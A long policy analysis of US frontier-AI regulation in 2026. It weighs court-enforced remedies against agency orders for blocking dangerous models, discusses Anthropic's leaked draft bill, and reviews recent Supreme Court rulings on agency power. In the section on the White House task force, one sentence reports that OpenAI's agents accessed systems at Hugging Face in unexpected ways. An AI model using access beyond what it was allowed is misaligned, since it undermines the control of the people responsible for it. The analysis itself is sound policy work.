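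The White House accord of 29 September, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", dealt with the companies' internal safety work. Duball describes it as part of a self-regulatory approach. Five days later, Trump used social media to announce a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will coordinate federal work on AI and answer to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

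Trump did not say what powers the task force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out. A president can tell officials to coordinate, but only Congress could give such a group the power to fine a company or block a model. The SI Force has so far relied on agreements. On 3 December it met the six companies that had signed the accord and settled dates for some of their commitments:

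- By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a real problem, since OpenAI's agents accessed systems this way at Hugging Face in July.

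The SI Force may have more influence than its legal position suggests, because its members run agencies that do have legal powers. The FTC can sue a company for deceiving consumers, so it might sue a developer that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one. The Pentagon can refuse to buy from a company. As with GPT-5.6, developers may comply with a request because of what officials could do under unrelated laws.

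In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked the government's testers at CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. This raises the risk of political pressure on evaluations, particularly while the rules for using them are secret.

### Limits on agencies or a clear statute

Critics of government power see the June letter as an example of what an agency can do when nobody has to approve its decision first. The Cato Institute measured it against basic principles of the rule of law. A company should know the rules, be able to follow them in advance and face only officials with clear authority, and the government should treat like cases alike. Cato thought the letter failed or was doubtful on every count. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argues that such unexplained interventions will make companies delay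 new models, and that drug-style licensing, which the paper also opposes, would at least be more predictable.

Supporters of stronger regulation see the letter as the result of having no proper law. Officials who believed a model was dangerous had to rely on a statute written for other purposes and a legal theory that might not survive in court. The next administration might be unwilling to take that legal risk, or might face a danger that export controls don't address, such as an American using a model to make a biological weapon. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive a clear power to restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

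These positions are closer than they sound, since Cato also wants a statute and the essay that opposes licensing argues for one too. Anthropic said in its statement on the letter that government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a judge must approve a restriction before it takes effect. The June events give some support to each answer. The letter took effect within hours, probably faster than a lawsuit could have. But if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, hundreds of millions of people lost a useful product for more than two weeks over a few minor flaws.

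Anthropic had already listed court enforcement as an option in the Advanced AI Framework two days before the June letter arrived, so its experience that month was not the source of the idea. That experience may have strengthened the preference for courts in the October draft.

A new AI law might not prevent a repeat. If Congress required an AI regulator to go to court but left export controls alone, an administration that expected to lose in court could have the Commerce Department send another letter. The Center for American Progress therefore proposes protections that would apply to any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". Congress could also make the new procedure the only way to block a model over the risks it covers, with a narrow exception for actual transfers of weights abroad.

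## Whether the agency should order remedies itself or ask a court

The Commerce Department's June letter took two models off the market before any judge had seen the evidence. Under Anthropic's October draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model. The Advanced AI Framework had left legislators to decide whether an agency could order remedies itself. It lists possible responses to a violation and several ways to limit the agency's power to impose them on its own.

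### Fines, release bans and limits on use

The mildest remedy is a fine for deploying a model whose risks the developer has not adequately reduced. A fine punishes something that has already happened, so the public loses little if a court takes a year to decide on it.

The agency could also bar a developer from deploying more covered models until the developer corrects the violation. Customers would keep the products they already use, but a company that releases a new model every few months would soon be under pressure to comply. This remedy suits violations such as failing to file a risk report or giving an evaluator too little access, because the developer can end the ban by providing the report or the access. It does nothing about a dangerous model already on sale, and a developer with no launch planned for months could put off complying until then.

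For extreme cases, Anthropic proposes limits on the use of models already deployed. Instead of having a model switched off, an agency might require the developer to disable one function or to serve only customers whose identity it has checked. An order in June limited to the disputed cyber functions would not have disrupted most customers' work, although it might not have stopped someone who knew how to get around the safeguards.

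Victims could still sue for damages. Amodei wrote in November that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage and strongly agrees with it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But courts award damages only after the harm has happened, and no developer could afford to cover the losses from a pandemic.

### Who has to act first

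The framework's options differ mainly in what happens to the model during a legal dispute. One would let the agency issue an order itself, which the developer could challenge through a fast court review. Another would require the agency to sue for every remedy. A third would let it impose a provisional remedy when a catastrophe is imminent, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic also suggests a fast-tracked lawsuit for emergencies. The table adds a design borrowed from merger law that the framework does not mention.

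| Design | The model while the case is pending | Who has to go to court | If the judge is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency order with fast review | Off the market | Developer | The model stays off the market |
| Provisional remedy | Off the market for a set period | Agency | The model returns when the period ends |
| Waiting period, then lawsuit | Unreleased until the period ends | Agency | The developer may release it |
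| Lawsuit only | On the market, unless a judge grants an emergency order | Agency | The model stays on the market |

Court delays hurt the developer if the agency's order is already in force, and the public if the agency must win a lawsuit first. A provisional remedy shifts that burden from the developer to the public on a fixed date, when the order lapses, so the agency has a strong reason to come to court with its evidence ready. The law would have to stop the agency from issuing a new order as soon as the old one lapsed, for example by requiring new evidence each time. Otherwise the agency could keep a provisional remedy in place indefinitely without a judge's approval.

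### The October draft's procedure

Anthropic's draft bill would let the agency obtain remedies only by suing. Anthropic confirmed on 16 October, the day Politico published the draft, that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The process starts when an independent evaluator finds an "imminent enumerated risk", which it must report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

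Bot Mutiny, citing Politico, reports that the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from the end of the assessment. METR's review of Anthropic's automated-research risks took nine weeks. An evaluator that saw something alarming in the second week of such a review might have no duty to report it for almost two months. A better rule would start the 72 hours when the evaluator first has good reason to believe the risk exists.

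Commerce then decides whether to petition the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge must decide "without deference" but may still find the evaluator's report convincing as evidence. The developer can bring its own experts, however, and a judge who has never seen a cyber range would have to settle a technical dispute about one. Commerce would probably rely on CAISI, and the developer can spend more on the case than CAISI's entire annual budget.

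The judge must also consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. For example, a hospital may depend on the model, and a wrongly blocked developer could lose its lead over competitors.

The draft bars any other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. This looks like an attempt to prevent another June letter, but it may not succeed. The bureau that handles export controls is part of Commerce, so a ban on other departments might not cover it. A letter restricting foreigners' access is also formally a limit on exports, even if the developer has to suspend the model to comply. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino has since said that the court procedure "doesn't replace" export controls or the government's other national security powers. On that reading, an administration could skip the slower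 court procedure and use those powers to act quickly without a judge.

### Objections to the draft

The leak put Anthropic "on the defensive", according to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). Hashim said the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Encode's Nathan Calvin said the text made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than under existing law, partly because it would also prevent states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

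Calvin may be right, but nobody knows how strong the existing powers are, because no court has ruled on whether export controls can cover the use of a model, and a state court asked to block a model would have few precedents. The draft would replace these uncertain powers with a single power that is clear but hard to use.

Charlie Bullock's main objection in October, about price competition between evaluators, is also relevant to the court procedure. Commerce would get much of its information about a model from an evaluator that the developer had chosen. If that evaluator found nothing, the department might have no case to bring. Mowshowitz makes the same point when he says the evaluator will probably be the government's only way to see inside the company.

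Mowshowitz's main complaint is that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He points out that it did this in June, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He would prefer a formal power that a developer could quickly challenge in court. LawAI wrote that the government was apparently "caught by surprise" in June, and called a federal law an urgent necessity.

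### Anthropic's replies

A spokesperson at first defended the draft, telling Politico that it represented the framework's proposals, which were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." By 19 October Cimino had published a longer answer. He wrote that the draft put the framework into legislative language, and that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices. The aim, he wrote, was to let Commerce ask a court to block a dangerous model, "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment."

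That aim is sensible, but the draft does little to achieve it. A department that must make a separate case gets little support from the evaluator. Cimino defended a meaningful standard of proof, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He made a firmer promise about preemption. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption part.

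Amodei replied after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying reasonable things about legislation but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) dates Amodei's post to Monday 7 December. He said some congressional offices had asked for the text, and he took responsibility for two mistakes: his team had packaged the language so that it looked like a complete bill, and the preemption wording was too broad.

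He also said he had never read the draft. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he explained that it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill, or even a first draft. He said that for a serious attempt he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on these policies. Both statements may be sincere, since a company can support a set of policies without having settled the wording. But congressional staff who received the text had no obvious way to know how little weight to give it.

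According to 凤凰网's paraphrase, Amodei's post also argues that a regulator that has to prove its case often ends up stricter than one that can block models at will. A law granting that broader power may be laxer in practice because the regulator never has to justify its decisions to a court.

The FAA's record gives some support to having a court order remedies. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX on its own authority after the Lion Air crash, but it waited 135 days. An agency with the power to act may not use it, and one with wide discretion can settle disputes privately on lenient terms. An agency that expects to face a judge also has to hire experts and collect evidence, which may make it better at finding real dangers.

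But having to go to court does not make an agency more willing to act either. It makes each case more expensive, so other things being equal the agency will bring fewer cases. Under the draft, nobody corrects an agency that ignores a dangerous model, although a court can correct one that blocks a harmless model. Amodei's argument would be stronger if the law also required Commerce to act on an evaluator's warning, or at least to explain publicly within a few days why it had not.

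### Emergency powers in workplaces, chemicals and mines

Cimino's comparison with urgent workplace and chemical dangers is broadly fair, because the government goes to court in both fields. But the laws in both fields favor the regulator more than the draft appears to.

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a judge can issue a temporary order without first hearing from the employer, but the order can last no more than five days. Mowshowitz considers this a take-it-down-first approach "with a fig leaf". If the Labor Department arbitrarily refuses to go to court, the act lets a worker who is at risk sue to make it do so.

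The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency sue over an imminently hazardous chemical. Since 2016 the act has required the agency and the court to ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical qualifies. The October draft, by contrast, requires the judge to consider the developer's losses.

Mining law takes the opposite approach. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine must order people out of the affected area at once, and the operator can challenge the order afterwards. Congress has therefore used both designs for dangers to workers. Two plausible reasons are that a mine roof can collapse before a court can act and that an evacuation is easy to reverse. An agency order against an AI model would likewise be easiest to defend when the danger is fast-moving and the order is brief.

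### How a judge decides on an injunction

If the agency has to sue, the case may turn on what the judge does in the first few days. A full trial can take a year or more, and by then the model would be obsolete. The agency would therefore ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds until the case is over. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court set out the usual test. Whoever wants the injunction must show four things:

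- It is likely to win the case.
- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
- The balance of hardships is in its favour.
- The injunction is in the public interest.

The government could probably meet this test if a model can break into hospital networks and its safeguards have failed. Evaluators could demonstrate the attack on a copy of a real system, and money cannot compensate a patient who dies because the hospital's computers are down.

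The test is much harder to meet for a model with a 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. In *Winter* the Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, rejecting a lower court's view that a possibility was enough. A 1% chance is not likely in any ordinary sense. Government lawyers could argue that exposing the public to the risk is already a harm, but they could not count on a judge to agree. The traditional test is poorly suited to low-probability catastrophes because judges consider the probability of harm separately from how much is at stake.

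In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let the judge do this without hearing the other side if sworn facts show that irreparable harm will occur before that side can respond. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period for good reason. If Commerce had had a suitable statute and solid evidence in June, it might have obtained an order on the day it sent the letter. It would have had to present that evidence under oath, whereas Commerce did not specify the danger in its letter.

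Some courts used to apply an easier test when agencies asked for preliminary injunctions, but the Supreme Court restricted this practice in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024). Starbucks had fired several workers in Memphis who were trying to form a union. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects the right to organise, began a case against the company and asked a court to order the workers reinstated while the case was pending. The lower courts asked only whether the board had reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law and whether an injunction would be "just and proper". The Supreme Court held that they should have used the traditional four-part test. It objected that the easier test made judges defer to the board's preliminary view of its own case.

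After the decision, the phrase "without deference" in the draft AI law changes less than its critics suggest, because a judge deciding on a preliminary injunction would give an agency's prediction little special weight anyway. If the phrase were deleted, the agency would still have to meet the four-part test.

The Court also said that the traditional test applies unless Congress clearly replaces it. This partly addresses Calvin's complaint that the draft mentions only the harm from blocking a model, because a judge would have good grounds to read the draft alongside the traditional test, which includes the harm from not blocking the model. But Congress can write a different test if it does so plainly. It could tell judges to multiply the size of a possible catastrophe by its probability, or to suspend a model temporarily when the agency raises a serious question about it.

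### Merger review as a middle course

Antitrust law shows how a regulator can depend on courts and still prevent harm. Before 1976 the government often learned of an illegal merger only after the companies had combined. It sued in 1957 over El Paso Natural Gas's takeover of a rival pipeline company, and the companies did not separate until 1974. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it.

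During that time, officials can end the wait early, let it run out or ask for more information. Asking for more extends the wait, normally until 30 days after both companies have supplied it, which gives them a reason to answer quickly. Officials make such a request for only a few per cent of reported mergers. If they still object at the end, they have to sue because they can't forbid the merger themselves, but the wait lets them go to court before the companies complete it.

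An AI version would work similarly. The developer would send the agency its system card, its risk report and the evaluator's opinion, then wait 30 days before release. If the agency did nothing in that time, the developer could release the model. The agency might clear a small update to an existing model in a day or two. Developers would already be partly familiar with the idea, because the June executive order set up a voluntary version of early access.

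Merger law also provides a different test for injunctions. When the Federal Trade Commission asks a court to stop a merger, the judge must by statute weigh the interests on both sides and consider how likely the commission is to win. The commission does not have to prove irreparable harm separately. This test would suit a case about a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe much better than the traditional test does.

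But merger cases are too slow to copy exactly. The commission sued to stop the supermarket chain Kroger from buying Albertsons in February 2024. The companies agreed to hold off until the judge ruled, and he granted a preliminary injunction that December. Albertsons abandoned the deal the next day. An AI developer whose model was losing value every week would be less willing to wait. The law would need to keep the model off the market while the judge decided, and require a ruling within perhaps two weeks.

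Merger cases often end with the preliminary ruling, because companies that lose it give up. AI cases would probably end there too, since few developers would fight for a year over a model they could replace in three months. The first hearing therefore has to be done well, and the judge needs access to independent experts from the start.

A waiting period before public release also doesn't cover internal use, which carries some of the danger from automated research. To address this danger, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes "speed limits" among five principles for legislation. They are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. His December post called this measure a waiting period. Courts could enforce such a rule fairly easily, because a judge would only have to check whether the developer had waited long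 enough, without deciding how dangerous the model was.

### What mistakes cost

Any of these designs will sometimes leave a dangerous model on the market or take a harmless one off it. A simple calculation shows when each mistake matters more. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that a dangerous model does $50 million of damage a day, after subtracting its benefits, and that blocking a harmless model costs its developer and users $10 million a day. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, blocking it during the review is cheaper when:

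50*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 10 / (10 + 50) ≈ 17%

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Average cost of blocking it for 30 days | Average cost of leaving it available for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $285 million | $75 million |
| 17% | $250 million | $250 million |
| 40% | $180 million | $600 million |

The break-even point is well below 50%. A judge who blocked only models that were more likely than not to be dangerous would leave a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous on the market, at an extra cost of $420 million. A temporary block should therefore require less certainty than most civil judgments do. The same calculation applies to a permanent block, but by then the review should have moved the estimate much closer to 0 or 100%.

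Whether agency orders are better than lawsuits depends on how often the agency is right that a model is dangerous. If 40% of the models it wanted to block were dangerous, immediate orders would do far less harm overall than leaving the models alone until a court ruled, but if only 5% were, lawsuits would do less harm. No AI regulator has a track record from which to estimate the percentage, and the two sides still dispute the one prominent case, Fable 5.

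Quick restraining orders make the choice less important. If the agency has to sue and a judge grants a restraining order on the third day, then at 40% the public bears an average of $60 million in damage before the order, and wrongful blocking over the other 27 days costs an average of $162 million. The total is $222 million, compared with $180 million for an immediate agency order and $600 million for a lawsuit with no temporary order. On these numbers, a fast restraining order removes nine-tenths of the disadvantage of going to court.

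Narrower remedies help too. If the agency could contain the danger by disabling one function, and doing so mistakenly cost $2 million a day, the break-even point would fall from 17% to about 4%. Faster decisions do not change the break-even point, because both costs grow with each day, but they reduce the cost of every mistake.

A waiting period for all models is harder to justify. If only 2% of new models are dangerous, a 30-day wait costs an average of $294 million per model and prevents an average of $30 million of damage. The benefit would exceed the cost only if a dangerous model did at least $490 million of damage a day, or if most of the 30 days overlapped with testing the developer would have done anyway. Some overlap is realistic, since SecureBio finished its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the public release. Early clearance for low-risk models would reduce the cost further.

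### Irreversible harm and political abuse

So far the calculation treats damage as a daily bill that stops when the government blocks the model. This is wrong for the worst cases. Someone who has already used a model to design a pathogen does not need it any more, and a court can't undo the theft of a model's weights. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model available for 30 days also creates a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. That adds an expected loss of $10 billion to the $1.5 billion of ordinary damage. Blocking a harmless model for 30 days still costs $300 million, so the break-even point becomes:

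300 / (300 + 11,500) ≈ 2.5%

Waiting three days for a judge also becomes much more expensive. If the risk of disaster is spread evenly over the month, a restraining order on the third day brings the average total for the 40% model to $622 million, compared with $180 million if the agency issues an order immediately. Mowshowitz's case for acting first is therefore strongest for biological weapons and loss of control, and weaker for a cyber ability that competing models already have, since attackers would use those models instead.

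This reasoning can justify too much. If the imagined disaster is large enough, the break-even point falls almost to zero, and an agency could block any model on a guess. The law should require some positive evidence of danger from the particular model, such as a test showing a dangerous capability or a broken safeguard, before the size of a possible disaster counts. Delay can also do irreversible harm if the model would have helped doctors save lives, although a two-week delay would rarely matter much.

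The risk of political abuse favors the opposite answer. Suppose that 30% of the models an honest agency wants to block are dangerous, which is above the original 17%. If half of the agency's orders are meant to punish companies that have annoyed the president, and those companies' models are harmless, only 15% of the blocked models are dangerous. The agency's orders would then do more harm than good on average, even though its honest officials are as accurate as before.

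Abuse also harms companies that never receive an order. A developer that has seen a rival lose its main product may stop criticising the government or agree to demands unrelated to safety. If this raised the cost of each wrongful block from $10 million to $40 million a day, the break-even point would rise to 44%. The power to sue can intimidate companies too, but a threat is weaker when the official making it must produce evidence for a judge.

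Congress could let the agency issue an order before going to court only when the harm would be both fast and irreversible, and make the order expire after perhaps ten days unless a judge upheld it. It could also require a supporting finding from an independent evaluator whom the developer had not chosen. A hostile official would then need an outside expert's support to issue an order and a judge's approval to extend it. For slower dangers, the agency could go to court first.

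Congress could also discourage abuse by making the government pay developers when it wrongly blocks an AI model. A private company that asks for a preliminary injunction normally has to post security to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong, but the federal government is exempt. The compensation would have to come from general funds, because an agency that had to pay from its own budget would hardly ever risk blocking anything. If compensation were $10 million a day, CAISI's annual budget of $15 million would cover a day and a half.

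## What the US Constitution and administrative law allow

Since 2024, the Supreme Court has reduced federal agencies' power to impose fines and interpret statutes, and has increased the president's power over the people who run them. Congress can still adopt most of the designs proposed for an AI regulator, but how it drafts them now matters more. The Court has never ruled on a law that lets an agency block an AI model, so applying its decisions to such a law involves some guesswork.

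### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of civil cases that courts of law traditionally heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge-fund manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. The Supreme Court held that the manager and his firm had a right to a jury, mainly because civil penalties are a form of punishment. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling might call more than 200 statutes into question, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) recounts.

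Under *Jarkesy*, an AI agency probably could not fine a developer for misleading statements about risk without a jury trial, because the offence resembles ordinary fraud. The government would have a better argument for fining a developer without a jury over a late report. In 1977 the Supreme Court let a workplace-safety agency fine employers without a jury for breaking rules unlike anything in the common law, and in *Jarkesy* it distinguished that case without overruling it.

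In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (June 2026), the Supreme Court left agencies another way to seek fines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had assessed fines of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies paid, then argued that they should have had a jury. Eight of the nine justices upheld the FCC's procedure because the companies had never been obliged to pay. If a company ignores such an order, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury then hears the whole case afresh. Until the government wins, the company owes no interest, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings.

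Congress could copy this procedure for AI, but it would have to keep fines separate from release bans. If the agency treated an unpaid fine as an uncorrected violation and barred further deployments, the developer would in effect have to pay before a jury heard the case. The agency could still act on the facts behind the fine, such as a missing risk report, as long as the developer could dispute them again.

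The FCC procedure also makes fines a weaker deterrent. Suppose an agency assesses a $100 million fine, and the Justice Department has a 50% chance of suing and an 80% chance of winning if it does. The expected fine is $40 million, and the agency would have to assess $250 million to bring it back up to $100 million. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could let an agency bring its own lawsuits. Congress might also let companies choose between a cheaper agency hearing and a jury trial.

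The FAA's procedure for smaller fines would be a riskier model. It looks more like the SEC's than the FCC's, because a court collecting the fine may not reconsider it.

A pending case could restrict agencies further. The Labor Department imposed about half a million dollars in penalties on Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, over a visa programme for seasonal workers. Bloomberg Tax's *Justices to Review DOL Agency Judges' Power Over Work Visas* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled against the department's in-house judges. According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC*, the Supreme Court must decide whether the department may make even the initial decision in such cases. The Court set argument for 10 November 2026 (Supreme Court docket, *No. 25-966*, 2026) and would normally rule by the following summer. The FCC procedure would probably survive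 a win for the farm, because FCC orders under it bind nobody until a jury has decided.

### Orders that stop a release

A company has a weaker claim to a jury trial against a release ban than against a fine. A ban, like an injunction, prevents future harm, and judges traditionally granted injunctions without juries.

The main limit on a ban is due process, which normally requires the government to give a company notice and a hearing before taking away something valuable. The Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt dangerous surface mining at once, with a hearing afterwards. The law set objective criteria for the inspectors and gave operators prompt review.

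Due process therefore does not require Congress to choose court enforcement. An agency may block a model before holding a hearing if the danger is urgent and the developer gets a quick, fair hearing afterward. The export-control order of June 2026 would be a poor example to follow, because the only internal appeal went to the head of the bureau responsible. Special rules could apply if blocking a model restricts speech.

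### Who decides what "unacceptable risk" means

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. Under it, an AI regulator told to block models that pose an "unacceptable risk" could largely have decided what that phrase meant. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although an agency's expertise may help persuade them.

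Suppose an agency blocks a model because it estimates a 1% annual chance that the model will contribute to a biological attack. Judges would give the agency considerable leeway on whether the evidence supports that estimate. But they would decide for themselves whether a 1% risk is "unacceptable" under the statute, unless Congress had left that judgment to the agency.

Congress can still let an agency decide which risks are unacceptable. The Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that a statute may let an agency define a term, or give it flexibility with a word such as "reasonable". A judge then checks that the agency stayed within its authority and explained its decision. Government lawyers would argue that "unacceptable" is also a flexible word, and a developer would argue that it sets a legal standard for judges to interpret. Congress could avoid the dispute by writing "a risk that the agency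 determines by rule to be unacceptable", or by setting a numerical limit.

The October draft goes further than *Loper Bright* requires by having the judge decide the facts, as well as the law, without deferring to the agency.

*Loper Bright* is also relevant to who pays for evaluators. Fishing companies objected to a rule that made herring boats pay for the observers on board, arguing that the statute did not clearly allow this. The Court sent that dispute back to the lower courts without resolving it. If an AI law required independent evaluations but did not specify who paid, developers could bring a similar challenge to a compulsory fund.

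### Why old statutes are a weak basis for licensing

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency claimed that a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act let it push electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court rejected this claim under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for powers of great economic and political significance. The Court had reasoned similarly earlier that year when it stopped a workplace-safety agency from requiring vaccination or testing for about 84 million workers.

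A president who tried to license all frontier models under an existing law would face the same objection. The law would predate the technology, the industry is worth trillions of dollars, and Congress has debated AI licensing for years without enacting it. A 2023 presidential order used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report test results, which is a much smaller step than requiring approval.

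Where national security is involved, government lawyers can reasonably cite Justice Kavanaugh's 2025 statement that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine in that field or in foreign policy. Export-control law also expressly allows the Commerce Department to require licences, so a court might treat the June dispute as one about the meaning of "export" and resolve it without the doctrine.

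The reply weakened in February 2026, when the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977 law on international emergencies did not authorise the president's tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Judges could use either ground to reject AI licensing based on an old law.

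A new statute that plainly lets an agency block models would remove most of this risk, but it would not let the agency expand its mission. If Congress gave the agency power over the four listed risks, the agency could not block a model on the grounds that it might put people out of work.

### Delegating power to agencies and private bodies

The Constitution also limits how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate, but this limit rarely constrains agencies. A statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a fund for phone and internet service even though the FCC decides how much companies must contribute. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* reports that the Court later declined to hear a refrigerants company's case that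 would have given the justices a chance to change the test. A law that told an agency to keep models from creating a serious risk of mass death would almost certainly meet the test.

Congress has much less freedom to give power to private bodies. The fund in *Consumers' Research* had a private administrator, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that the FCC kept the final "decision-making authority". The court was applying the ruling to a 2020 law that let a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national horse-racing rules under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

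Two appeals courts disagree about whether the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act (HISA) is constitutional. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (December 2025) because the FTC has the final say over the main rules and enforcement decisions. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit reaffirmed its view that the law's enforcement provisions are unconstitutional, even after *Consumers' Research*. TDN's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA* quotes the court's objection that the horseracing authority could search premises, levy fines and seek injunctions "all without the FTC's say-so".

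Oklahoma has asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The federal government's response, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), describes the authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC. The Fifth Circuit first ruled against the law in November 2022 (FBT Gibbons, *Off to the Races*, 2026), so an AI regulator built the same way could face years of uncertainty.

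FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, has faced a similar challenge. It tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure. Expulsion would probably have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the decision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington let the procedure continue but barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the case, ruling that Alpine was likely to win on this point. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

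The safest rule for an AI body modelled on FINRA would be that a government official must approve any order to block a model before it takes effect. In an emergency, approval need take only hours. Thomas would leave large fines and the suspension of released models mainly to the body's government supervisor. He notes that some courts have indicated the supervisor must be able to edit the body's rules as well as approve them.

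Private evaluators carry less legal risk because they publish opinions and leave the decision to someone else. Even where the framework treats an evaluator's finding as a violation, the agency would still decide how to respond, which should be enough to survive a legal challenge. A law that banned release without an evaluator's approval and gave the developer no appeal to the agency would be much more vulnerable.

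### The president's control over regulators

In 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal except for reasons such as neglect of duty. Congress then created many agencies with similar protections. President Trump nevertheless dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He also fired Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

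On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* to uphold the dismissal of FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter and overrule *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house or sues on behalf of the United States. It also held that the president must be able to remove at will any official who exercises such power.

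An AI regulator would need at least one of these powers to block a model. This applies to court enforcement too, because the executive branch decides whether to sue. Under the October draft, a president could have the Commerce Department sue a company that criticised him and ignore a dangerous model from a company he liked. A judge could reject the unjustified suit but could not make the department bring the one it had avoided.

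On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An AI agency would have no such history. The ruling against removal protections may also affect aviation, because the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals against FAA certificate orders, has protections similar to those the Court struck down.

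Congress may still be able to create an independent testing agency. The justices contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and they declined to define the full extent of executive power. Congress could argue that it may therefore protect the head of a body that only examines models and publishes results from removal by the president. The lower courts would have to decide whether that is right. An office that works for Congress, like the Government Accountability Office, would have a stronger precedent.

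The Congressional Research Service lists other ways to limit presidential control, such as a quorum or a supermajority vote. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, at most three of them held by the president's party, and needs four votes to block a model. The president's party could not block a model alone, but if the president dismissed the other two members and left their seats empty, the commission could not block any model. A supermajority rule guards against political attacks on developers but makes it easier to leave a dangerous model on the market.

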